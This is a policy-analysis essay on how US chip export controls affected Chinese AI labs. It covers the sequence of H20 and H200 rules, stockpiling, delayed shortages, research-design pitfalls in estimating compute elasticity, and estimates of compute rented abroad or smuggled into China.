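On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s earlier that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. Chinese companies had much more than that on order. The Institute for Progress counted orders for over 1.3 million H20s, compared with roughly a million already in China. At 15% of an H100 each, the ordered chips would have added about 195,000 H100-equivalents.

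BIS had not changed its chip limits, and the H20 still met all of them. The government instead relied on a separate restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers. The Institute for Progress had argued that the H20 orders probably broke this restriction, because the buyers would have needed about 500 separate data centres to keep each one small enough to comply. Under its interpretation, the clusters that Tencent used for Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek used for V3 probably broke it too. A chip could therefore be legal even if a large cluster built with it was not. Calculating the dose from the chip limits alone means assuming that nobody enforced the supercomputer restriction.

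Nvidia had no weaker chip to offer instead. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could not cut down its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, any further, The Decoder reported. The government began to issue licences for the H20 in July, and in August it announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that some Chinese customers had received licences by late August, but that Nvidia had recorded no H20 sales to China in its latest quarter and the government had not yet published a regulation for the 15% payment. Deliveries to Chinese labs had apparently not resumed, even though the ban had formally ended.

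On 8 December 2025, as JD Supra describes, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee. The rule followed more than five weeks later, on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits the new case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A seller still needs a licence, and has to certify among other things that:

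- sales to China will not delay orders from American customers;
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before export.

All five chips in the table are below these limits, so even the A100 and H100 qualify for review if they are still on sale in the United States. But BIS kept the presumption of refusal for shipments from outside the United States and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company could hope for a licence to put H200s in a data centre in Shanghai, but not in Malaysia.

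Allowing H200 sales to China was potentially the largest single change in the sequence. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that Chinese companies could buy just under a million H200s. That would be close to a million H100-equivalents, or nearly seven times the processing speed of the million H20s that the Institute for Progress counted in China in April 2025. How many H200s actually arrived depended partly on Beijing.

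### A dose that rose and fell

The next table lists the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese companies could legally buy at each stage. It covers only new purchases, not the labs' total stock of chips. The share in the last column refers to processing speed.

| Period | Fastest legal chip | Licence | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before late August 2022 | A100 | Not needed | 32% |
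| Spring to October 2023 | H800 | Not needed | 100% |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | Not needed | 15% |
| April to July 2025 | None from the Hopper generation | BIS had issued none for the H20 | 0% |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | Needed | 15% |
| From January 2026 | H200 | Needed | 100% |

The first rule did not lower this ceiling for long. The H100 had not yet reached customers when BIS restricted it, so by the spring of 2023 a Chinese lab could legally buy a chip with three times the processing speed of anything on sale before the controls. The lab was worse off than an American one because of the chip's slower links, but better off than it had been before the controls. The large drop came a year later. The last row understates China's disadvantage, because American labs had by then moved on to Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

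A researcher who treats the rule changes as a single event has to choose one figure for the loss of compute, and the estimated elasticity can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a lab has 80% of the compute it would otherwise have had for one year, then 20% for two years. If the true compute elasticity is 0.5, the lab runs at 89% of its normal pace in the first year and 45% in the other two, an average of 60%. A researcher who assumes the first rule's 20% loss for all three years would estimate an elasticity of 2.3, while one who assumes the second rule's 80% loss would estimate 0.32. Using the average amount of compute gives 0.56, which is much closer, but this requires knowing how much compute the lab had each year, and the rules alone are not enough to determine that.

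Reversals add another problem, because regaining chips may not undo the effects of losing them. A lab that spent two years writing software for H20s or Chinese chips keeps that software when H200s arrive, and engineers who left do not necessarily return. A recovery after January 2026 may therefore not show how much the earlier loss of chips slowed the lab. It would still be useful evidence if it closely followed large deliveries, because it would then be hard to attribute to anything else.

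### Rules that responded to results

In the forty-lab experiment, a coin flip decides who loses compute, whereas officials set the real controls after looking at what had happened so far. BIS wrote in 2023 that after issuing the first controls it "continued to study and assess their effectiveness", and learned that some chips below the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It issued the second round because the first had taken away too little compute.

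That was mainly a response to the chips on sale rather than to Chinese models. The H20 decision looks more like a response to the models, since it came less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Institute for Progress cited both DeepSeek's success and Tencent's use of the H20 when it called on the government to stop the shipments. The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would put the chips in supercomputers, which leaves open whether DeepSeek prompted the decision.

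If officials tighten the rules when Chinese labs do well, the estimated effect can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a group of labs normally gains 10 points a year on a capability index but gains 14 in one lucky year. Alarmed officials restrict more chips, and the next year the labs gain 10 again. Their annual gain has fallen by 4 points, even if the restriction did nothing. Now suppose the labs are improving for lasting reasons and would have gained 10, 14 and then 18 points. Officials act after the second year, and the restriction reduces the third year's gain from 18 points to 16. The annual gain has still risen by 2 points, so a restriction that slowed the labs appears to have helped them. Subtracting the change at American labs corrects neither error, because those labs had neither the luck nor the lasting improvement.

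When controls respond to Chinese labs' progress, economists can sometimes correct for this if they know how officials decide. For example, if officials banned the best legal chip whenever Chinese labs were less than nine months behind, a researcher could compare cases just above and just below that threshold. The US has no such rule, and Tang and Tran observe that the government has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or only influence the conditions in which it develops. The reasons for the controls also changed with the administration. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote mainly about denying China the means to build advanced weapons. When BIS announced the January 2026 change, it quoted its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Such commercial aims have little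 to do with how well Chinese labs were doing, so the 2026 loosening may have depended somewhat less on their results than the earlier tightening did.

### Why this is not a staggered design

Having several dates can be an advantage. In a staggered design, different groups receive the same treatment at different times. American states expanded Medicaid in different years, for example, so a researcher can compare a state that has just expanded it with one that will do so later, and repeat the comparison for each wave. A nationwide event such as a recession then affects both sides of the comparison.

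The export controls came in several rounds, but nearly every round applied to China. No group of Chinese labs kept full access until 2023 or 2025 and could serve as a comparison for labs that had already lost it. For each new rule after October 2022, the "before" period is also an "after" period for earlier rules.

The effects therefore pile up. Let a be the effect of the October 2022 rule on the labs' annual progress, b that of the October 2023 rule and c that of the 2025 licence requirement for the H20, with a subscript for the number of years since each began. Roughly,

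shortfall in 2023 = a₁

shortfall in 2024 = a₂ + b₁

shortfall in 2025 = a₃ + b₂ + c₁

This gives three observations and six unknowns. Another year adds one observation and at least three unknowns. A researcher can reduce the six unknowns to three by assuming that each rule has the same effect every year, but both sides of the debate have reasons to reject that. Lin and Heim expect the controls to have a larger effect over time, whereas in the model by Whitfill and colleagues a one-off loss of compute slows a lab only temporarily. The assumption also affects the estimates. If the shortfalls were 1, 3 and 3 points, it would imply that the second rule added 2 points and the third added none. But the same shortfalls would appear if the first rule took two years to have its full effect and the other two did nothing.

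A researcher can still use American labs as the comparison group to estimate the combined effect of all the rules. That may be enough for a forecaster if the total loss of compute is known. But this method compares one treated country with one untreated country. Adding more Chinese labs to the data helps less than it seems to, because they all faced the same rules on the same dates, along with whatever else happened in China at the time.

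Two features of the controls come closer to a staggered design. In October 2022 BIS tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations that it had added between 2015 and 2021 to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions. These organisations had lost access to some American technology years before everyone else. But BIS chose them for their links to supercomputing and the military, so their experience is weak evidence about commercial AI labs. The October 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to countries that the first rule did not cover. Those countries had few labs near the frontier, and their licence applications faced a presumption of approval, a much weaker treatment than the presumption of refusal applied to China.

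Chinese labs lost different amounts of compute, since some owned far more chips than others when each rule took effect. Comparing them by the size of that loss, rather than by date, would avoid some of these problems. That would require reliable chip counts for each lab, and few labs publish them.

Starting the comparison in October 2022 is a problem because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, about eight weeks after BIS announced the first rule and less than six weeks after the chip limits took effect. Companies in both countries then began to build large language models on a scale that few had contemplated, so almost all the data from after October 2022 come from a different kind of industry than the earlier data. Subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove this effect if it had been equal in both, but an American lab had made ChatGPT, and several of the most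 important Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, did not yet exist. Moving the start to October 2023 puts ChatGPT in the "before" period, but it leaves less than a year of comparable data from before the treatment, and the Chinese labs were already under the first rule during that time.

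## Delays and stockpiles before compute ran short

When the United States bans exports of a chip to China, Chinese labs keep the chips they already own but lose future purchases, so the shortage builds up over months and years. Firms that see a ban coming can postpone the shortage by buying early. Researchers therefore can't tell when compute ran short from a rule's start date alone.

### From a ban to a weaker model

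AI chips stay useful for years. SemiAnalysis still counted High-Flyer's A100s as part of DeepSeek's stock in early 2025, more than two years after the US restricted their sale to China. When the October 2023 rule came out, the Financial Times expected Chinese companies to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, according to ReadWrite's *US export controls challenge Chinese tech giants' AI goals*.

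New chips also take time to put to work. A lab has to find a site with enough power, order servers and connect thousands of chips, which typically takes about a year. Training then lasts weeks or months, and the lab usually spends more months testing and adjusting the model before release.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the United States banned the H800 chips used to train it. Sorting models by release date would place V3 after the ban, even though the ban had not affected the chips it was trained on. If installing chips takes a year and training and testing take another three to six months, the first models that the H800 ban could have weakened would have appeared in the first half of 2025. By the same rough estimate, the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 would first affect models released in the second half of 2026.

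Users may notice a shortage sooner, because a lab can take chips away from its customers overnight and give them to its researchers.

### Heim's argument that it was too early to tell

Lennart Heim and the policy researcher Sihao Huang made the best-known version of the delay argument in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, within days of R1's release. They wrote that hardware controls "operate with a time lag and haven't yet had time to bite." They dated the real restrictions to October 2023, because the H800, which China could buy until then, performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. China was still running data centres that it had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to upgrade or expand.

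They expected that test to be severe if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training. Even if it didn't, Chinese companies would have fewer chips for running their models, which Heim and Huang estimated takes 60% to 80% of a typical AI company's compute.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it shortsighted to treat DeepSeek's efficiency gains as evidence that the controls were futile. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* suggested that the controls might not have had time to fully affect Chinese companies.

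However, Heim and Huang also called the compute gap DeepSeek's primary constraint, and quoted Liang's complaint of July 2024 about the chip embargo. If a chip shortage was holding DeepSeek back in 2024, the controls were already having an effect. That effect could have been small compared with the one to come, but a researcher should still expect to find some effect in the 2024 data. Heim and Huang also cited Liang's estimate that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power for the same results. That figure is weaker evidence, because half of the disadvantage came from less efficient use of data, which could affect a lab with any number of chips.

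The more serious objection is that defenders of the controls can say "too early to tell" indefinitely, because each new rule gives them a later date to count from, such as December 2024, April 2025 or November 2026. Unless they name a date and say what should look different by then, no result can count against that claim.

Heim and Huang named a condition, the next upgrade, but not a date. In May 2026, Liang estimated that he would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer chips to train the model he wanted, which fits their condition fairly well. We can't tell from his estimate whether he would have had those chips without the controls.

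In May 2025, after the US government stopped H20 sales, Chinese industry executives said they had enough Nvidia chips to continue without disruption until early 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *China tech companies scramble to ditch Nvidia as Washington tightens export controls*. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, forecasts that the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms in 2027 will be 12 to 1, rather than 6 to 1, if Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The forecast has the merit of being testable, but it covers only the size of the compute gap. Even if the ratio reaches 12 to 1, the effect on Chinese models will depend on the compute elasticity.

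### Stocks and purchases

A simple example shows how long the delay argument can reasonably hold. Suppose Chinese labs own 100 units of compute when a rule begins. Without the rule, they would buy 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second, doubling their stock each year to 200 and then 400. The rule halves new purchases. In another version, the labs anticipate the rule and buy 50 extra units before it starts.

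| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Rule | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Shortfall | 0% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Rule, with 50 units bought early | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Shortfall | None | 0% | 25% |

The rule halves purchases at once, but after two years the labs are still well short of losing half their compute. More generally, if the stock would grow by a factor of g each year and the rule removes a share c of new purchases, then

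shortfall after n years = c × (1 − g^−n)

With c at one half and g at 2, the shortfall reaches 43.75% after three years and approaches but never reaches 50%. Faster growth makes the shortfall rise sooner, because old chips soon become a small part of the total. If the stock would have tripled each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, the shortfall would be 33% after one year and 44% after two. It would rise sooner still if old chips wore out.

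In this example, the early purchase delays the shortage by one year. The labs have no shortfall after the first year, 25% after the second and 37.5% after the third. They keep the 50 units, but these become a smaller share of the growing stock they would otherwise have had.

If these invented numbers are applied to the October 2023 rule, the shortfall when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 15 months later, would have been 29% without early purchases and 8% with them. By early December 2026, it would have been 44% without them and 38% with them. So if the firms had stockpiled, Heim had a good case in January 2025 that it was too early to judge the rule, but that case had little force left by the end of 2026. Anyone who still thinks it is too early has to argue that Chinese labs replaced the lost purchases in some other way, such as renting chips abroad. That would mean the rule reduced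 their compute only slightly, rather than just reducing it late.

Mistaking a cut in purchases for a cut in the stock also distorts estimates of the elasticity. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5. Over the two years, the labs would average 83% of their normal pace without early purchases and 93% with them. A researcher who assumed that the labs had lost half their compute from the first day would calculate an elasticity of 0.27 without early purchases and 0.10 with them, and the lower estimate would make it seem that compute hardly matters.

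### What Chinese firms bought before each rule

The best-known stockpile is High-Flyer's. According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported that by mid-2022 the fund had bought more than 10,000 A100s, then the most advanced AI chip on the market, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. The only other Chinese companies with as many A100s were four large technology firms.

High-Flyer probably did not buy these chips because it expected a ban. Liang said in 2023 that the company had grown from one chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and that it had always wanted to run larger experiments. The warnings came only in July 2022, and High-Flyer seems to have had its A100s by about then. According to The Straits Times' *The sweeping impact of new US semiconductor restrictions*, an American chip executive predicted wider controls that month, and on 27 July the chief executive of Lam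 Research, which makes chipmaking tools, disclosed that the government had told the company to stop some shipments.

The A100s were also a small part of DeepSeek's eventual compute, roughly 3,200 H100-equivalents at 32% of an H100 each. SemiAnalysis also credited High-Flyer and DeepSeek with at least 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, for a total of about 27,700 H100-equivalents. On these figures, the A100s and H800s made up a little under half of DeepSeek's processing power, and the rest came from H20s and from H100s that Nvidia was never allowed to sell to China. Heim and Huang, however, refer to reports of 50,000 H800s. If those reports were right, nearly all of DeepSeek's compute predated the October 2023 rule, and the case for a delayed effect would be much stronger.

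Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and then H800s. Government sources told CSIS that American officials had expected Chinese customers to be left with the V100, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip. Nvidia instead made the A800 by modifying finished A100s. It builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts, and it blew some of these fuses to slow the links between chips. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood by December 2022 that the rule was not working as intended, but it did not change the rule until October 2023.

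Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China in the year to 31 October 2023, though this includes products that few people use for AI. ReadWrite, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had stockpiled chips and placed $5 billion of orders with Nvidia. The new rule made delivery of those orders uncertain.

The clearest example of a buyer anticipating the controls involves high-bandwidth memory. News of the US plan to restrict it came out in July 2024, according to Lin and Heim of RAND, or in August, according to CSIS, and the rule followed in December. Industry sources told CSIS that by then Huawei had bought enough for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies.

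Huawei also had processors to use with its memory. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei held all the dies TSMC had made for it, enough for a million Ascend 910C chips at two dies each. About three-quarters of 910Cs survive assembly, so Huawei might end up with 750,000. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance when running trained models, which would make the stock equivalent to about 450,000 H100s for that work. Heim's later ChinaTalk essay, *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, puts the computing power of the chips TSMC made for China at about a million H100s. The estimates probably differ because they count different numbers of dies and measure performance differently. On either estimate, the December 2024 memory rule could hardly have reduced Huawei's output before the end of 2025.

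Chinese chipmakers also stockpiled machines. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, attributes one Chinese chipmaking breakthrough largely to lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, that firms had bought from the Dutch company ASML before restrictions took effect. CSIS's industry sources said that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, had enough of these machines to process 85,000 wafers (discs of silicon that each hold many chips) a month, but SMIC was producing about 20,000 a month with its most advanced process, 7-nanometre. Some of the machines serve an older process, but CSIS says the main obstacle was a shortage of American tools for other steps, such as etching and inspection, which a stockpile of lithography machines could not make up for.

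The H20 orders of early 2025 were much larger. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion of chips, according to the Institute for Progress, at roughly $12,300 each. At that price, the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold that quarter before the government stopped sales comes to about 370,000 chips. Even if all of them went to the three companies, Nvidia had delivered less than a third of their orders.

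It is unclear how much of this was stockpiling. The buyers may have expected a ban, since Lin and Heim were publicly calling for one in February. But DeepSeek's success had just increased demand for chips everywhere, and CSIS notes that rental prices for H100s rose on Amazon's cloud service too. Without controls, Chinese firms would still have bought chips to meet real demand, but not the chips they bought only because they feared a ban.

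The evidence is thinnest for stocks in late 2026. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance "are believed to have amassed large stockpiles" of advanced Nvidia chips, but does not say how many or who believes this. It also mentions a large number of H200s said to be in Hong Kong. Orders are a poor guide to the size of stockpiles. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that in November 2026 Chinese companies had about six million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 chips on order, worth about $70 billion, but expected to receive only tens of thousands within four months.

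Only Nvidia's own sales figures count as confirmed:

| Purchase | H100-equivalents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer's A100s, by mid-2022 | About 3,200 | Press report, which RAND and CSIS accept |
| Nvidia's sales to China in the year to October 2023 | Unknown | Confirmed in dollars by Nvidia, but not all AI chips |
| Orders from four firms in 2023 | Unknown | Press report; deliveries uncertain |
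| Huawei's stock of dies from TSMC | 450,000 to 1 million | Unnamed officials and Heim's estimate |
| Huawei's stock of memory | None without dies | Unnamed industry sources |
| H20 orders, early 2025 | About 195,000 | Figures from the Institute for Progress |
| H20s sold before the April 2025 ban | About 56,000 | Confirmed in dollars by Nvidia; the count is an estimate |
| Stocks of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, late 2026 | Unknown | Belief without a named source |

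### When the shortage showed

The executives who expected their chips to last until early 2026 were roughly right, though the shortage reached some labs earlier. In November 2025, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report that DeepSeek had delayed a model earlier that year because it lacked chips. By then the Chinese government had begun to influence who received SMIC's output. Nvidia disputed that China had a shortage. Michael Frank, a technology analyst who had recently visited the country, said researchers there felt they could get roughly 80% of the performance they would otherwise have had.

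A year later, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (another Chinese lab) and Alibaba said that their research had repeatedly slowed over the previous year, partly because they lacked compute, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers shortly after it released a popular model in July 2026. In mid-November DeepSeek began to limit its chatbot, including the length of the documents it would read, to free more chips for training.

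These reports place the start of a noticeable shortage between early 2025 and early 2026, one to two and a half years after the October 2023 rule. This delay is about what the stockpile example would predict, but the confirmation is weak. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees, a popular product can exhaust a lab's chips without export controls, and by 2025 Beijing was telling some data centres to stop using Nvidia chips.

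### How early buying changes the "before" period

Stockpiling affects a difference-in-differences estimate through both the "before" and "after" periods. The earlier example assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and a pace of 10 points a year at 100 units of compute. The comparison labs' compute doubles as usual. The table shows each lab's pace at the start and after one year, with its compute in brackets.

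| | Before | After one year | Change | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison labs | 10 (100) | 14.1 (200) | +4.1 | | |
| Treated lab, no early buying | 10 (100) | 12.2 (150) | +2.2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Treated lab, extra chips running before the rule | 12.2 (150) | 14.1 (200) | +1.9 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Treated lab, extra chips in storage until the rule | 10 (100) | 14.1 (200) | +4.1 | 0 | 0 |

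After a year, the lab that bought early and used its chips at once has lost nothing, since it has the same 200 units it would have had without the rule. Yet it appears to have suffered more than the lab with a real shortage, because its extra chips made it faster than usual before the rule and the return to its normal pace looks like a loss. If the lab had left the extra chips unused until the rule began, the researcher would correctly find no effect in the first year, but may wrongly conclude that losing compute does no harm.

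The obvious remedy is to end the "before" period at a point when no one yet expected the rule. That would mean about June 2022 for the first round and the month before the leak for the memory rule. The October 2023 rule is harder to handle this way because Chinese companies had good reason to suspect, perhaps from the day the H800 went on sale, that the US government would close the gap that let them buy it.

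The chips they bought in 2023 also distort estimates of two rules' effects in opposite directions. Because the chips arrived after the first rule, they make it look harmless. They also raise the pace before the second rule, and since any later slowdown is measured from that pace, the second rule looks more damaging.

### Why stockpiles differ between firms

Large firms can afford to buy chips they do not yet need. In December 2026, Mint predicted that chip stockpiles would soften the effect of the newest restrictions on Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are also first in line for the best Chinese-made chips. Mint considered the outlook much worse for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make no profit and have to keep releasing models to raise money.

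Early reports are weak evidence of the same pattern. Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also expected delays to his company's models. He said everyone in China had less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He was talking about compute abroad, which chips stockpiled in China can only partly replace.

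A researcher could leave American labs out by comparing a Chinese lab that stockpiled with one that did not, but firms did not stockpile at random. In the example, the lab without a stockpile has 75% of the other's compute after one year and runs at 87% of its pace, which gives the correct elasticity of 0.5. But if the lab with the stockpile was also richer and became 10% faster by hiring more engineers after the rule, the other lab would run at 79% of its pace, and the researcher would calculate an elasticity of 0.83.

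DeepSeek was a small lab, but it had an unusually rich and technically minded parent and started out with more chips than most of its rivals. Heim and Huang suggest that this early abundance made its later efficiency possible, because finding ways to use fewer chips takes a lot of trial and error, which itself uses chips. If they are right, DeepSeek is poor evidence of whether scarcity helps or hurts a lab.

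A better comparison would use differences that the firms did not choose. In October 2023 the US government brought the ban on Nvidia's H800 forward by 25 days, and buyers who had planned to receive chips in that window presumably lost them. Whether a shipment was scheduled for 20 October or 30 October may have had little to do with the buyer's talent or prospects. A researcher could compare firms whose chips arrived with firms whose chips did not, but would need delivery records for each firm, which neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers publish.

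## Compute rented abroad and smuggled in

The controls limited which chips Chinese firms could buy, but until November 2026, when BIS issued its rule on rented compute, the firms could legally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. Smugglers also brought restricted chips into the country. The Institute for Progress, whose figures the Hindustan Times reports, attributes nearly a quarter of China's AI compute to renting and a further fifth to smuggling. Neither appears in Nvidia's reported sales to China, so a researcher who estimates China's compute from those sales and Chinese production will overestimate how much the controls reduced it.

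### Why renting was legal

The rules governed where a chip went and who owned it. A firm in Shanghai needed a licence to buy H100s, whether for a data centre at home or for its own data centre in Malaysia. But as TechSpot explains, a non-Chinese company in a permitted country could buy the same chips and sell the Shanghai firm access to them as a cloud service.

Whether Chinese firms owned or rented chips abroad made a large difference. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Chinese firms were already renting roughly that much computing power abroad.

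The US government could have closed this gap earlier. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS can attach conditions, including on remote use, to licences for chips going to foreign data centres. Until November 2026 it had not set conditions on remote use. Tan thinks officials probably did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. He also suggests they may have had reasons to leave it alone, since renting kept customers for American cloud companies, gave Washington some view of what Chinese firms were doing, and kept a restriction available for later.

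Export controls are harder to apply to data centres inside the United States, because a chip sold to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS therefore has little authority over who uses the chip. A bill to give BIS that authority passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and a revised version had passed the House by May 2026. Tan expects that Chinese firms also rent compute in the United States, but there is much less information about this. He thinks they prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily in the United States.

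### Who rented, and where

The known deals of late 2025 were fairly small. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. At about 2.5 H100s per B200, Tencent's chips were equivalent to roughly 37,500 H100s and INF Tech's to perhaps 5,750. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. But they had more than twice the processing speed of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

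Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have signed contracts for five to seven years.

The number of rented chips then grew quickly. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual data centres to count new capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Sites there whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, more than three times the roughly 195,000 in the H20 orders that the April 2025 licence requirement interrupted.

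Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs two of them, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Some of those chips may not be used to develop AI models, because ByteDance also needs compute to recommend videos to its users.

Before the November rule, analysts expected rented compute to keep growing but disagreed about how much. The Institute for Progress projected that it would rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. SemiAnalysis expected overseas leasing by the largest Chinese cloud companies to double by 2029. SemiAnalysis measured leasing in electrical power, and newer chips do more calculation per watt, which may explain part of the difference.

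### Why the estimates of rented compute differ

Estimates of the rented share of China's compute range from about a fifth to more than a third. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips China had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home and rented. A month later, King's (2026) *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* set a lower and an upper bound. The Institute for Progress's totals come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report from October 2026. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* quotes an estimate by Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm.

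| Estimate | Date | Rented compute in H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | 37% | Simulation based on known projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones |
| King | May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million | None given | Reported rentals at the bottom, all chips available to rent worldwide at the top |
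| Institute for Progress | October 2026 | 1 million | 22% | Projected total for 2026 of 4.6 million, from all four sources |
| Hutong Research | November 2026 | None given | About 30% | Analyst's estimate |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20%, or a third of what can train frontier models | New model of China's total compute |

King's upper bound of about 9 million H100-equivalents is so high because it counts every chip that Chinese firms could have rented. She calculated it by taking the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and chips reserved for American frontier labs. She thinks the number they actually rented is probably near 670,000, provided the press reports behind that estimate are accurate.

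The other estimates differ less on rented chips than on the rest of China's compute. If the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a fifth of the total, the total in ChinaTalk's November model is about 6 million, compared with 4.6 million for the Institute for Progress and 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's April article. The same 1.2 million would be 26% of the Institute for Progress's total. The rented share in ChinaTalk's estimates fell from more than a third to a fifth, but the estimated amount of rented compute rose.

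ChinaTalk's two figures for rented compute are also hard to reconcile. If Chinese firms were renting 1.03 million H100-equivalents in April and kept them, growth in Johor and Batam should have pushed the total well past 1.2 million by November. The newer model presumably starts from a lower figure.

The November article's "third" refers to a smaller total, the compute that China can use to train the most advanced models. Rented chips make up a larger share of this total because they sit in much larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. If all 1.2 million are usable for such training, China's total for it is about 3.6 million, and some 40% of the country's compute is of little use for it. In April, ChinaTalk had doubted that Chinese firms could do large-scale training on rented chips, because of delays in communicating with distant data centres. That is hard to reconcile with Alibaba and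 ByteDance having trained their newest models this way. A lab can run the whole training job inside the foreign data centre, so delays in communicating with China should matter little.

China's total compute is uncertain too. Nick Corvino, in a companion article for ChinaTalk, also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April, using a different method: he estimated how much compute Chinese AI services and labs need. The agreement offers limited reassurance because he calculated a minimum of about 558,000 and then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. If he had assumed 15%, his estimate would have been 3.7 million, and his own range runs from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

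Some widely quoted figures leave out rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. It uses customs and production data, which track where chips are located. A chip that Oracle owns in Batam and rents to a Chinese company counts as Indonesian by location and American by ownership. It would count toward China's compute only if chips were counted by user, which is the measure that matters for the dose.

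### How much compute was smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and close to what the American lab xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. The researchers lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

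The main weakness of Epoch AI's estimate is its assumption that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there are no such rates for chip smuggling.

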